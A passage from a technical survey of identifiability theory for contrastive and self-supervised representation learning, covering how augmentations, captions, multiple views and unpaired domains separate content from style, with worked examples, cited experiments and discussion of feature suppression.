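SimCLR also departs from the theorem by scaling each representation to length 1, which puts the outputs on a sphere instead of in a cube. The shape can affect how well an encoder recovers the hidden variables. *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* reports experiments with encoders trained on rendered objects whose ten hidden variables filled a box. Linear regression recovered the variables with an R² of 97% when the encoder's outputs also filled a box, but only 66% when they lay on a sphere. Those experiments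 tested a different theorem, in which every hidden variable changes slightly between views and the aim is to recover all of them, so the size of the drop may not carry over to content and style.

### Methods without an entropy term

The popular methods SimSiam and BYOL compare only views of the same image and have no explicit entropy term to prevent collapse. Instead, SimSiam adjusts the encoder through only one of the two views at a time. BYOL does this too, and also computes the second representation with a slowly updated copy of the encoder. Von Kügelgen and colleagues left open whether these methods increase entropy indirectly, and their theorem does not cover either method.

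Barlow Twins is a partial exception. It trains each output to agree across the two views and different outputs to be uncorrelated. The perfect solution in the proof minimises this loss, but von Kügelgen and colleagues warn that other solutions may minimise it too. Suppose c₁ and c₂ are independent standard normal content variables, and the encoder outputs c₁ and (c₁² − 1)/√2. These two outputs are uncorrelated, have variance 1 and agree perfectly across views, so the loss is at its minimum even though c₂ is missing entirely. Style can't leak into the outputs at the minimum, so Barlow Twins has the same weakness as the entropy-based objective, but in a more severe form.

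Theory has recently reached another family of methods, joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which make predictions about representations without reconstructing pixels. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, present what they describe as the first identifiability result for JEPAs. The method they analyse, LeJEPA, combines the alignment loss with a term that pushes the representation towards a standard normal distribution. They assume that the hidden variables z are independent standard normals and that all of them drift between views:

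z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²)·η,

where η is fresh noise and ρ lies between 0 and 1. Under this assumption, a linear function of z has a correlation of ρ across views, but a purely quadratic function has a correlation of only ρ² and a purely cubic one ρ³. If ρ is 0.9, these correlations are 0.90, 0.81 and 0.73. Any nonlinear distortion therefore worsens alignment, and the best encoder returns z up to a rotation or reflection.

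A rotation can still mix content with style, as the tilted axes do. Hua and colleagues remove this ambiguity by adding pairs that share content. After a rotation, the content part of the representation has the form A₁₁c + A₁₂s, and agreement across the new pairs forces A₁₂ = 0 by the same argument as in the linear case. Because a rotation preserves lengths and angles, the other part of the representation then can't contain content. Their method recovers content up to a rotation or reflection, which is much more precise than recovering it up to an arbitrary invertible function. But it requires the hidden variables to be normally distributed, and Klindt and colleagues prove that no other distribution in the class of models they study would give linear recovery.

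If every view copies the content exactly, the pairs can't be used to tell one content variable from another. To recover the variables individually, Smith lets the content vary slightly between views and records the strength of this jitter for each image. If the horizontal and vertical positions of a figure respond differently to that strength, their sum and difference have correlated jitter at some strengths. A learner that requires uncorrelated jitter can then reject the sum and difference, as with the images taken by day and by night. Smith proves that, in a model with normally distributed jitter, distinct responses to the recorded strengths identify each content variable separately. Using this method on images requires designing augmentations that target the right variables.

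### Predicting style without leaking it

Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested the third theorem on synthetic data with five content variables and five style variables. A random neural network mixed all ten into the observations. They trained an encoder with five outputs with InfoNCE on pairs of observations, then used nonlinear regression to measure how well its outputs predicted the true content and style. The table gives the average R² over three random seeds.

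| Data-generating process | R² for content | R² for style |
|---|---|---|
| Every style variable changes; all variables independent | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Each style variable changes with probability 0.75; all variables independent | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| As above, with dependence within content and within style | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| As above, with content also influencing style | 0.99 | 0.80 |

These figures come from corrected code, after a GitHub user found a bug in the original implementation.

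The encoder recovers content almost perfectly in all four settings. The highest score for style, 0.80, comes from a setting where content causes style. Style is partly predictable from content in that setting, so the score doesn't necessarily mean that most of the style has leaked into the representation.

For example, suppose that s = 2c + u, where c and u are independent with variance 1. Style then has a variance of 5, of which content accounts for 4. An encoder that outputs exactly c therefore predicts style with an R² of 0.80, even though its output contains only content. A leaky encoder that outputs c + s/2 predicts style with an R² of 0.95. Someone who doesn't know the true content can't tell from either score whether the encoder leaks style, because a high score could mean that content strongly influences style.

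A style intervention does distinguish the two encoders. If we draw new values of s at random, independently of c and with the same variance as before, and render the images again, the R² for predicting style from the first encoder's output falls to zero. For the leaky encoder, it falls only to 0.56. We can also test an encoder on a single image by changing the image's style and checking whether the representation changes.

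The simulation did not include such a test, but we can make a rough estimate of the result from how von Kügelgen and colleagues generated the data. They drew the strength of content's influence on style at random, and for typical draws the true content alone would predict style with an R² of roughly 0.8. The score of 0.80 is therefore about what we would expect without any leakage, although three seeds are too few for a precise comparison.

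The score of 0.37, however, means that some style must have leaked into the representation. Content and style are independent in that setting, so a representation of content alone would have an R² of about zero for style. Von Kügelgen and colleagues explain the leak by the correlations among the content variables. Five strongly correlated variables carry less separate information than five independent ones, so the encoder has spare capacity and can increase entropy by using it for style. An encoder at the exact minimum would not do this, so the leak reflects the difference between the theorem's objective and what training achieved with a limited number of comparison images. The correlated style changes may also have contributed, since some combinations of the style variables then change very little and the alignment loss hardly penalises encoding them.

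Comparing an encoder's representations of paired views it did not see in training is a practical way to check for style leakage, because each pair is a small intervention on style. If the two representations differ, some style has leaked. This check won't detect dependence on a style variable that the augmentations never change.

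## What goes wrong when real augmentations miss the assumptions?

The theorems about paired views assume that an augmentation copies content exactly and gives style new values. A real crop or colour shift edits pixels without access to the hidden factors, so it may damage content or leave unchanged a factor the user wanted to remove. Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested how much this matters by training encoders on rendered images with known factors.

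### Seven objects with known factors

The Causal3DIdent dataset contains renderings of seven classes of object: a teapot, a hare, a dragon, a cow, an armadillo, a horse and a head. Besides the class, ten numbers describe each image: three for the object's position, three for its rotation, one for the position of a spotlight, and one each for the hues of the object, the background and the spotlight. The class influences the object's position, rotation and hue. The spotlight's position also affects where most of the objects are placed. Hares tend to blend in with the hues around them, while dragons tend to contrast with them.

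The researchers made some pairs of views with ordinary augmentations: crops enlarged to full size, colour distortion, and rotation of the whole picture by multiples of 90 degrees. For other pairs, they chose new values for some of the hidden factors and looked up the rendered image closest to those values. For each kind of pair, they trained a network with eight outputs using InfoNCE, then tried to predict every factor from the outputs. The table gives average R² scores over three random seeds. The class score appears to be plain accuracy, since its lowest value, 0.14, is what guessing among seven classes would give.

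| How the views differ | Class | Object position | Object rotation | Spotlight position | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Picture rotation | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
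| Direct change of hues | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Direct change of positions | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

Direct changes preserved the class every time. Ordinary augmentations did so reliably only when crops and colour distortion were combined, which also works best for SimCLR on photographs. Von Kügelgen and colleagues conclude that this combination isolates class as the sole content variable, but that seems too strong because the same encoder also retained the spotlight's position, with a score of 0.93.

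When the augmentation changed hue directly, the object's hue and its rotation both scored 0.30. The encoder should discard hue, which is style here, and keep rotation, which is content. But class influences both, and a rough calculation from the sampling rules suggests that class alone would predict each with an R² of about 0.3. So the encoder removed hue, as the theory predicts, but contrary to the theory it also lost almost everything about rotation beyond what class implies. Much of the rotation information was still present one layer earlier, where rotation scored about 0.7. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suspect that training used too few comparison images to make every content variable worth keeping. The lookup of the closest image may also have contributed, since it would have let the rotation shift a little between views.

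### How background colour displaces the class

With small crops alone, the encoder learned the background's hue perfectly and nothing about the class. Cropping changes where the object sits and how much of it is visible, but it doesn't change the background hue, which therefore counts as content. Class is supposed to be content too, and an encoder at the exact minimum of the entropy-based objective would keep both.

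InfoNCE trains the encoder to match each view to its partner. Picking that partner out of 512 images takes nine bits. Knowing which of seven classes an image belongs to provides at most 2.8 bits, but a finely measured hue can provide all nine. Once the encoder can identify the partner from hue alone, the loss is close to zero, and learning the class barely reduces it further.

Adding colour distortion to the small crops raised the class score from 0.14 to 1.00, so the crops had not destroyed the class information. The distortion made hue useless for matching, so the encoder had to use something else. But a stable background hue does not always displace the class. When the researchers changed positions directly, background hue scored 0.97 and class still scored 1.00. Hue seems to displace the class when the crops also make the class harder to match. The lookup may also have helped the encoder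 keep the class when positions were changed directly, since it would have reproduced hues only approximately.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues found a similar pattern in real photographs of objects on a robotic arm. None of their augmentations changed the camera's height, which scored 1.00 in all five tests. Object shape never scored above 0.03, even with crops and colour distortion combined. This is weak evidence about shape, because the images were only 64 pixels wide and a supervised network scored 0.25 for shape on the unaltered photographs. But the results do suggest that the combination of augmentations that succeeded on Causal3DIdent doesn't work on every dataset.

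Researchers call this problem feature suppression or shortcut learning. According to *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026), Chen and colleagues showed in 2021 that a few bits of an easy shared feature can completely prevent a network from learning competing ones. *Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026) demonstrates the effect during training by adding a different watermark to the top left corner of each photograph in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. Both views of a photograph carried the same watermark, and once the network had learned to read it, SimCLR's loss quickly fell to zero. Without watermarks, the loss fell much more slowly.

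The choice of comparison images matters as well. *Your contrastive learning problem is secretly a distribution alignment problem* (2025) includes a proposition that if an image, its partner and all the comparison images share some feature, every encoder that minimises the limiting InfoNCE loss suppresses that feature. If each batch contained only hares, for instance, knowing that an image showed a hare would not help to find its partner.

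Shortcuts can also arise without anyone planting them. In *CytoNet* (2025), researchers trained SimCLR on microscope images of human brain tissue and looked up the nearest neighbours of four random patches. The neighbours resembled the patches in tissue structure and blood vessels, but often came from a different area of the brain. Four patches are a small sample, and blood vessels are a shortcut only if the goal is to identify the brain area. *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (2026) likewise defines feature suppression relative to a chosen list of targets, so a representation suppresses features if it misses at least one of them.

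### Where augmentations depart from the model

The theorems assume that an augmented image has the form f(c, s̃), so the original process could have produced it. Colour distortion violates this assumption. Causal3DIdent has one hue for each coloured part of the scene, but the distortion can alter colour in about three independent ways, so many distorted images lie off the data manifold. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that the distortion introduces extra factors, and that the encoder may store whatever stays constant among them instead of the class. This might explain the score of 0.42 for class with colour distortion alone. For example, the distortion leaves every edge in place, so the encoder could match views by the layout of edges without recognising the object.

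Pixel edits also tend to change several factors together. Rotating the picture turns the object and moves it. Linked changes like these can leave some combination of style variables fixed, which violates the theorems' assumptions. A crop shifts and enlarges everything in the frame by the same amount, so the ratio between the width of an object and the width of its shadow doesn't change. An encoder can store that ratio without making alignment worse, even if the user thinks of both widths as style.

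The theorems assume continuous factors, but class is discrete. An encoder that outputs only the class takes seven values, so the entropy in the theorem, which is defined for continuous outputs, is minus infinity. The contrastive objective has a milder form of this problem. In a batch of 512 images, knowing the class narrows the search for the partner to about 73 candidates, which leaves a loss of at least log 73, or about 4.3. Encoding any other feature that the two views share, such as the spotlight's position, reduces the loss further. So training would not produce a representation of class alone even if all the other assumptions held.

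The theorems also concern the global minimum with unlimited data. Real training stops near a minimum and estimates entropy from a finite batch, so a shortcut can make the loss nearly zero before the encoder has captured all the content.

Some augmentations destroy part of the content. The small crops kept as little as 8% of an image, and a crop that size may show only background. *Post-Training Augmentation Invariance* (2025) defines a collision as a case where augmentation makes two different inputs identical. If a crop from a photo of a hare and a crop from a photo of a horse are the same patch of green, an encoder that is fully invariant to cropping must give both photos the same representation. The paper therefore requires invariance only to augmentations that cause no collisions, and adds that near-collisions are the main obstacle in practice.

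Even rare collisions can give a shortcut a lower alignment loss than an encoder that identifies the animal. Suppose an encoder outputs 1 for a hare, −1 for a horse and 0 for bare background, and one crop in ten misses the animal. In 18% of pairs, exactly one view shows the animal, and the squared distance between the two outputs is 1. The alignment loss is then 0.18, while an encoder that outputs the background's hue has a loss of zero.

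### When nothing stays exactly fixed

If cropping disturbs everything to some extent, content and style differ only in degree. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024), in *InfoNCE*, object that earlier theories either let all hidden variables vary equally between views or kept some of them fixed. They argue that real augmentations, such as crops of a few pixels, change each variable by a different amount. Their modified loss, AnInfoNCE, provably recovers the variables in a model of this kind.

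A linear example shows how such differences affect an ordinary encoder. Suppose the hidden variables are independent with variance 1, and the encoder has k uncorrelated outputs, each with variance 1. Minimising the alignment loss then makes the encoder keep the k variables that change least between views. If the mean squared change is 0.2 for an object's visible shape and 0.01 for the background's hue, an encoder with one output keeps the hue and drops the shape, even though the shape is also fairly stable.

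Smith instead defines the stable content as the average over many views of the same source image. If the content's fluctuations around this average are normally distributed, and some further conditions hold, every equivalent model still keeps style out of the content. However, these assumptions are hard to check on photographs. Nelson and colleagues make the same complaint about an earlier contrastive theorem. It assumes that augmentations disturb the hidden variables in a particular way, which nobody can verify without access to those variables.

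### Too few or too many outputs

The theorems also assume the user knows the number of content variables. In simulations with five of them, von Kügelgen and colleagues varied the number of encoder outputs. With fewer than five, the encoder learned a lower-dimensional mixture of the content, and with more, it used the spare outputs for style. When the content variables were correlated, three outputs were almost enough to capture all five, so an encoder with five outputs had two free for style.

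Spare outputs attract style even if training finds the exact minimum. Suppose one output already holds the content and a second holds b·s, where s is a normal style variable with variance 1. Let δ be the mean squared change in s between views. If we ignore any limit on the size of the output, its contribution to the loss is

b²δ − ½ log(2πe·b²).

The entropy term makes the loss infinite at b = 0. The minimum is at b² = 1/(2δ), so with δ = 1 the best encoder stores style with a coefficient of 0.71. Stronger augmentation shrinks this coefficient but never makes it zero.

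The right number of outputs is hard to choose because it depends on the augmentations. On Causal3DIdent, colour distortion should leave eight factors fixed, and adding crops should leave fewer. Von Kügelgen and colleagues used eight outputs throughout and report that other choices mostly gave similar results. That is reassuring, but a user can't determine the correct number from the images, and couldn't run the same check without knowing the factors.

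### How much leakage a small loss permits

Training never reaches an alignment loss of exactly zero. In the earlier linear encoder ac + bs, suppose c and s are independent standard normal variables and the output has variance 1. If the mean squared change in style is 1, b can be 0.1 at a loss of 0.01.

On data like the training data, style accounts for 1% of the variance of this encoder's output, and the sign of the output agrees with the sign of c about 97% of the time. If a style intervention adds 10 to s, the output moves by 0.1 × 10 = 1, which is one standard deviation of content, and the agreement falls to about 66%. To limit the movement to 0.1, b would have to be 0.01 and the loss 0.0001. For a fixed limit on the movement, the tolerable loss is inversely proportional to the square of the style shift.

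Nonlinear encoders can be much worse. For example, an encoder could output c + max(0, s − 5). In training, s exceeds 5 in fewer than one case in three million, so the alignment loss is below one ten-millionth. After a shift of 10 in s, the output typically moves by about 5. This encoder does not reach the exact minimum that the theorem requires, because every value of s is possible, but we could not detect this with any realistic training set. We can extrapolate from the style changes that the augmentations produced to larger ones only if the encoder is linear.

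### Approximate identifiability

Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024) show in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* that nearly correct assumptions don't automatically lead to a nearly correct representation. Their example starts with two independent normal variables and twists the plane by an angle that depends on the distance from the centre, which leaves the distribution unchanged. They then approximate the twist with a piecewise linear function. In theory, such a function can be identified from the data up to a linear transformation. But the data have almost the same distribution as they would without the twist, and a variational autoencoder that started from the true solution moved away from it during training and ended at a plain rotation of the data.

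The guarantee fails in this example because piecewise linear functions can approximate any continuous mixing function arbitrarily well, including incorrect ones. Buchholz and Schölkopf show that the hidden variables can be recovered up to a small error if the mixing function almost preserves small distances and the variables are independent and non-Gaussian. Even Causal3DIdent doesn't satisfy the independence condition, because a hare's hue in that dataset depends on its surroundings.

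In more recent work, Nelson and colleagues relax their definition of statistical identifiability to allow an error of at most ε between training runs. For the inner layers of a broad class of networks, they prove a bound on ε proportional to √(2L + L²), where L measures how strongly the later layers stretch or shrink small distances. If L is 0.01, the square root is 0.14, and reducing L a hundredfold reduces it only about tenfold. Because ε is a worst case over the data distribution, it would reflect the ramp above s = 5 that an average loss misses, but it measures only disagreement between runs.

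Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure*, bound the distance from the true hidden variables. They consider a chest X-ray in which the hidden variable is the state of a lung cancer and the nuisance is how deeply the patient breathed in. The disease can affect breathing, and breathing alters several regions of the image at once, so the regions remain dependent even when the state of the disease is known. Earlier theorems assumed that they would be independent. The new bound on the error is

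ε ≤ (κP + κ̂P̂)/C,

where P limits the size of the departure from independence and κ, which is at least 1, amplifies it. The symbols with hats refer to the fitted model, and C measures how clearly different hidden states produce different image distributions. The bound shrinks in proportion to the departures, which is better than a square root. However, κ and C depend on the unknown process behind the images, and the theorem is about regions of single images, so it doesn't say how much a collision or an off-manifold crop would cost a contrastive encoder.

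### Choosing what to ignore

Augmentations determine what a classifier built on the representation will ignore, and they are often chosen before its task is known. *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (2025) gives the example of cropping, which makes a representation less sensitive to hidden parts of an object but harms tasks that need invariance to category and viewpoint. It describes as an open question how the data, the loss and the augmentations needed for a desired representation are related in general. It derives suitable augmentations only for kernel models, which are simpler than deep networks.

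Von Kügelgen and colleagues urge particular caution in medical imaging, where a change that looks like style to an engineer may matter for a diagnosis. They also warn that augmentations can affect the underlying factors in unexpected ways, so users may discard different information from what they intended. Someone who adds small crops to make a classifier ignore an object's position could end up with a representation that encodes the background colour but nothing about the object, as happened on Causal3DIdent.

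## What other data can separate content from style?

Two small crops of a photograph may have little in common except the colour of the background. Other kinds of pairs share different information. A caption, for instance, usually names the object in a photograph but often leaves out the background. Unpaired images can also help separate content from style if each is labelled with its source.

### Images with captions

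An image and its caption come about in different ways, and each contains details that the other lacks. Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, therefore give each modality its own mixing function and its own private variables:

x₁ = f₁(c, s, m₁)

x₂ = f₂(c, s̃, m₂)

Content c is the same in both modalities. Style may differ, as when a writer describes an olive-coloured teapot as brown. The private variables, such as the teapot's rotation (m₁) or the phrasing of the sentence (m₂), each affect only one modality and are independent of everything else. The other assumptions are the same as in the theorem for augmented pairs.

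Images and text need separate encoders, g₁ and g₂. Training minimises the expected distance between g₁(x₁) and g₂(x₂) minus the average entropy of the two outputs. At the minimum, each encoder block-identifies the content.

A linear case shows why the private variables drop out. Let g₁ = a₁c + b₁m₁ and g₂ = a₂c + b₂m₂, where c, m₁ and m₂ are independent with variance 1. Then

E[(g₁ − g₂)²] = (a₁ − a₂)² + b₁² + b₂²,

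which is zero only if both encoders ignore their private variables and encode content in the same way. The nonlinear argument is similar. Turning the teapot changes the image but not the caption, so an image encoder that responded to the rotation would sometimes disagree with the text encoder.

Daunhawer and colleagues tested this on a version of Causal3DIdent with captions. Each caption gave the object's shape, its rough position and a colour word from one of three randomly chosen palettes. It did not mention the object's rotation, the spotlight's position or the background colour. Image encoders with at least about four outputs captured shape and position well, and encoders of every size mostly discarded the three factors the captions omitted. Background hue, which replaced the class in the representation when the views were small crops, does not help to find the matching caption.

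Some other information did leak into the encoders' outputs. Encoders with more outputs than the content needed also kept the object's colour, partly because position influences colour in this dataset. The text encoder kept some of the phrasing. A classifier could predict the type of phrase from its output with 48–80% accuracy, whereas guessing would give about 20% if the five types were equally common. Daunhawer and colleagues attribute this to phrasing being discrete, whereas the theorem assumes continuous variables. They also conclude that an encoder of unlimited size can keep any factor the modalities share, even if it is not truly invariant. If captions of elephants often mention grey, a model trained on image–caption pairs may therefore encode grey as well as the animal.

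Captions also restrict content to what people write down. A classifier for a disease that radiologists' reports never mention would get little help from pairs of X-rays and reports.

### Many partial views

A patient might have an X-ray, an MRI scan and a blood test, each of which depends on some aspects of the patient's health and not on others. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, study any number of such views. Their running example has six hidden variables, z₁ to z₆, and four views, each of which lacks one variable:

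| View | Missing variable |
|---|---|
| x₁ | z₆ |
| x₂ | z₄ |
| x₃ | z₅ |
| x₄ | z₃ |

Views x₁ and x₂ share z₁, z₂, z₃ and z₅, while all four views share only z₁ and z₂. So z₃ is content when the views are x₁ and x₂, but style when all four are used.

If the encoders for any group of views minimise an alignment loss and maximise entropy, they block-identify the variables that all the views in the group share. The hidden variables may depend on each other, but their joint density must be positive almost everywhere, and each view must determine the variables it contains. As with captions, an encoder for x₁ can't use z₄ and still agree with an encoder for x₂, because x₂ doesn't contain z₄. To show that the encoders keep everything the views share, Yao and colleagues rely on the proposition discussed earlier, which seems to need a further condition when there are several content variables.

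Positive density rules out perfect copies but still allows near copies. Suppose z₄ and z₆ have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.95. Their mean squared difference is then 2(1 − 0.95) = 0.1, so encoders for x₁ and x₂ incur only a small penalty if they use z₄ and z₆ in place of shared content. This could easily happen with a finite sample and more encoder outputs than the shared content needs.

Four views form eleven groups of two or more, and training new encoders for each group would take a lot of computation. A second theorem needs only one encoder per view, with a binary selector for each group that picks the outputs that must agree. The method doesn't need to be given the block sizes, because among the solutions with the lowest loss it chooses the one whose selectors keep the most outputs. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that this optimisation is hard, and in their main experiment with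 images and text they supplied the correct selections.

We can sometimes split the blocks further. If the data identify two blocks, they also identify the variables common to both, because the two learned blocks can serve as a pair of views. They identify the rest of a block only if it is independent of the common part. In the example, each group of three views shares z₁, z₂ and one other variable. If that variable is independent of z₁ and z₂, we can isolate it, and in this way recover z₃, z₄, z₅ and z₆ separately. But z₁ and z₂ stay mixed because they occur together in every view.

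The independence matters because the remainder is not uniquely defined without it. If z₃ = z₁ + u, with u independent of z₁, then z₁ and u carry the same information as z₁ and z₃. A method that requires the remainder to be independent of z₁ would find u rather than z₃.

In simulations with independent variables, the learned blocks predicted the shared variables almost perfectly and the others not at all. Separating individual factors in images was much harder. The method scored 0.42 out of 1 on images of a robotic arm and 0.30 on rendered objects, compared with 0.11 and 0.09 for an earlier autoencoder.

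Adding a view to a group can shrink the block that the views share but never enlarge it, so more views are not always better for a classifier. The X-ray and the MRI scan may both contain information about a fracture, but the block they share with the blood test may not.

### Unpaired domains

Two hospitals usually X-ray different patients, so nobody can pair their images. The learner knows only which hospital, or domain, each image came from. The standard model is

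x⁽ⁿ⁾ = f(c, s⁽ⁿ⁾),

where n is the domain. The mixing function and the distribution of content are the same everywhere, and only the distribution of style changes. Since the learner can't compare two images of the same content, it compares distributions, and looks for a ĉ with the same distribution in every domain.

This goes wrong if the domains differ in content. Suppose 10% of patients are ill in one hospital and 50% in the other. A classifier that uses a perfectly matched ĉ must label the same share q of patients as ill in both. Its error rates are at least |q − 0.1| and |q − 0.5|, so they average at least 20%, however much training data it gets.

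*Partial Disentanglement for Domain Adaptation* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2022) and *Multi-Domain Image Generation and Translation with Identifiability Guarantees* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2023) proved identifiability results for models of this kind. *Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains* (Shrestha and Fu, 2024) and *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) replaced some of the assumptions. All four papers require the domains to differ enough, a condition called domain variability. For any set of content–style combinations that has positive probability and that content alone does not define, such as "brightly lit hares", the probability must differ between at least two domains.

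Identification of the content block follows almost directly from the domain variability condition. Suppose ĉ depends on style. Then for some region of ĉ values, the set of content and style combinations that map into it can't be defined by content alone. By domain variability, this set has different probabilities in two domains. But ĉ has the same distribution in every domain, so the probabilities must be equal. This is a contradiction, so ĉ depends only on content.

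Taken literally, no real collection of domains meets the condition, because it covers every set A. Suppose brightness is normally distributed with variance 1, and its mean is 0 in one domain and 1 in another. By symmetry, a brightness between −0.5 and 1.5 has the same probability in both, about 62%, so the domains violate the condition even though they clearly differ. Lyapunov's theorem on the range of vector measures implies that sets with equal probability in every domain exist for any finite number of domains with continuous styles.

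A weaker condition, which requires different probabilities only for sets that some smooth encoder could produce, also fails once content has two dimensions. Suppose the content is the horizontal and vertical position (a, b) of a figure, where a and b are independent standard normal variables, and brightness s is independent of position. Let ĉ be the position rotated about the centre of the screen by s radians. At every brightness, ĉ has the same distribution as (a, b). So ĉ is independent of s and has the same distribution in every domain, yet it changes whenever the brightness does.

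If the label is the sign of a, the sign of the first coordinate of ĉ is always right at s = 0, no better than chance at s = π/2, and always wrong at s = π. Adding more domains doesn't help, however their brightness varies. A single pair would normally expose the error, because the same figure at two brightness levels would have two different representations. The results about content therefore look much less secure for unpaired domains than for pairs.

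The four papers also aim to recover style, but under different assumptions. The theorem of Kong, Xie and their colleagues, as restated by Shrestha and Fu, assumes that all hidden variables are independent within each domain. It also requires at least 2n_s + 1 domains for n_s style variables, or 11 domains for five variables. The proof compares the first and second derivatives of each style variable's log density across domains. This gives 2n_s quantities, each requiring one domain to compare with a reference domain. Under these conditions, the theorem identifies the style variables individually.

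Shrestha and Fu assume only that the content block is independent of the style block, and their theorem allows as few as two domains. The rotation example satisfies both independence assumptions, so neither assumption can rule it out.

Shrestha and Fu also don't need to know the number of content and style variables. With too many style outputs, a learner could set ĉ to a constant and put the whole image into ŝ. A constant has the same distribution in every domain and is independent of everything, so this useless solution meets both constraints. They exclude it by choosing the solution whose ŝ has the fewest nonzero coordinates, so ŝ has none left over to encode content.

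#### A condition on derivatives

Independence of content and style is often unrealistic, as the camouflaged hares show. Timilsina and colleagues allow dependence and instead restrict how the two act on the image:

(∂f/∂cᵢ) · (∂f/∂sⱼ) = 0 for every content variable i and style variable j.

This is the right-angle condition of Simon and colleagues, but it applies only between content and style, not within either block.

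The proof assumes that ĉ depends only on c and shows that ŝ depends only on s. Since ĉ doesn't depend on s, changing s alters the image only through ŝ, so the true and learned styles move the image in the same directions. A small change in c moves the image through ĉ and through any dependence of ŝ on c. The total movement is at right angles to the style directions by assumption, and the learner enforces the same for the part through ĉ. The part through ŝ must therefore be at right angles to them too. It also lies in the space they span, so it is zero, and ŝ does not depend on c.

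Brightness shows how demanding the condition is. Let x = s·y(c), where y(c) is the picture at a brightness of 1. For a single content variable, the product of the two derivatives is

(s/2) · d‖y(c)‖²/dc,

which is zero only if changing the content leaves the total squared brightness of the picture unchanged. Moving a white figure across a black screen does so, but enlarging the figure does not. In the second case, a learner could meet the condition by taking s·‖y(c)‖ as the style, which mixes the lamp's brightness with the figure's size.

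Timilsina and colleagues prove that small departures from right angles let only a limited amount of content into the learned style, and state that these departures don't affect the learned content. But the right-angle condition may matter for content too. In the rotation example, raising s while holding ĉ fixed also moves the figure around the screen. If the true model meets the condition, the false model violates it, so a learner that enforces the condition would reject the false model.

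#### What the experiments measure

Both papers tested their methods by training image generators. One dataset has photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals, with each group treated as a domain. Content is then roughly the animal's pose, and style is roughly its breed. These domains are suitable for turning a cat into a dog in the same pose, but a classifier that used only this content would have very little information about species. The choice of domains determines what counts as style, just as the choice of augmentations does.

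Shrestha and Fu held content fixed, varied style, and measured how much the generated images differed. On the animal faces, their method scored 0.50 and Xie and colleagues' method scored 0.16. When Timilsina and colleagues compared the two methods, the scores were much closer, at 0.40 and 0.34, and Xie and colleagues' method scored slightly higher on human faces. The two comparisons may have used different settings. Variety in generated images is also only indirect evidence of identification, since nobody knows the true hidden variables of these photographs.

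Timilsina and colleagues tested the derivative condition on handwritten digits whose colours depended on the digit. When they penalised departures from right angles, the generator could change the digit and keep the colours consistent, which it often could not do without the penalty. On the animal faces, the generator trained without the penalty turned a tiger into a leopard when only the pose should have changed.

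### Augmentations that keep style

Standard training on augmented pairs discards style, even when a later task needs it, such as the colours that distinguish similar bird species. In *Self-Supervised Disentanglement by Leveraging Structure in Data Augmentations*, Eastwood, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023) instead use the same augmentations to sort style into separate spaces.

Colour distortion and rotation give three kinds of pair: views that differ in both, views with the same colour distortion but different rotations, and views with the same rotation but different colour distortions. Each kind trains a separate part of the representation. The content space must match across views that differ in both colour and rotation, so it can encode neither. The colour space must match only across views with the same colour distortion, so it can encode colour but not rotation.

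So far, the colour space could still hold a second copy of the content. The method therefore rewards the joint entropy of all the spaces, which a redundant copy doesn't increase. A separate entropy term for the content space ensures that the content goes there rather than spreading across the others.

Eastwood and colleagues prove that controlling which augmentation settings two views share identifies the content block and the individual style variables, provided each augmentation changes its own style variable. The method needs no new images. According to Timilsina and colleagues, the style result requires content and style to be independent. Eastwood and colleagues report that the extra style information improved performance on later tasks after training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

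### Recorded augmentation strengths

None of the methods so far separates content variables that always occur together. Smith proves that grouping many views by their source image isn't enough to separate them, even if the content fluctuates independently in each coordinate. If the fluctuations have the same size for every source image, we can rescale the coordinates to equal variance and rotate them, and the new coordinates fit all the grouped views as well as the original ones.

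Smith's remedy is the recorded variation in strength described earlier. For example, let t be the recorded strength for an image, and let the figure's horizontal position vary between views with variance eᵗ and its vertical position with variance e²ᵗ. The sum and difference of the two positions then have a correlation of

(eᵗ − e²ᵗ)/(eᵗ + e²ᵗ) = −tanh(t/2).

The correlation is zero at t = 0, −0.46 at t = 1 and +0.46 at t = −1, which rules out the sum and difference. If both variances were eᵗ, the correlation would be zero at every t and the ambiguity would remain.

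In general, the logarithm of each coordinate's variance is a linear function of the recorded strengths. Smith calls the slopes of this function the coordinate's variance fingerprint. Coordinates can be identified individually unless they share a fingerprint, in which case they can be identified only as a group. A single recorded strength can be enough to identify any number of coordinates individually, provided their slopes differ.

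The theorem assumes that the content of each source image is normally distributed around its mean, and that every combination of mean and strength can occur. The proof compares two source images with the same strength but different means. The log of the ratio of their densities is a linear function of the true content, so it's normally distributed. In a competing model, this log ratio could be a quadratic function of the learned content. But a quadratic function of normal variables is normal only if its quadratic part vanishes, so the learned content must be a linear function of the true content, plus a constant. The theorem also requires the coordinates to be uncorrelated at every strength, which rules out mixing between different fingerprints.

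In Smith's synthetic test with four content and two style variables, the average correlation between each content variable and its matching coordinate rose from 0.78 without variation in strength to 0.997 with moderate variation. The learner had to infer which strength affected which coordinate. In linear tests, giving each coordinate its own strength worked much better than using a single strength with distinct slopes, although both satisfy the theorem's conditions.

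The image tests used dSprites, a dataset of simple white shapes, and augmentations that shifted and zoomed them:

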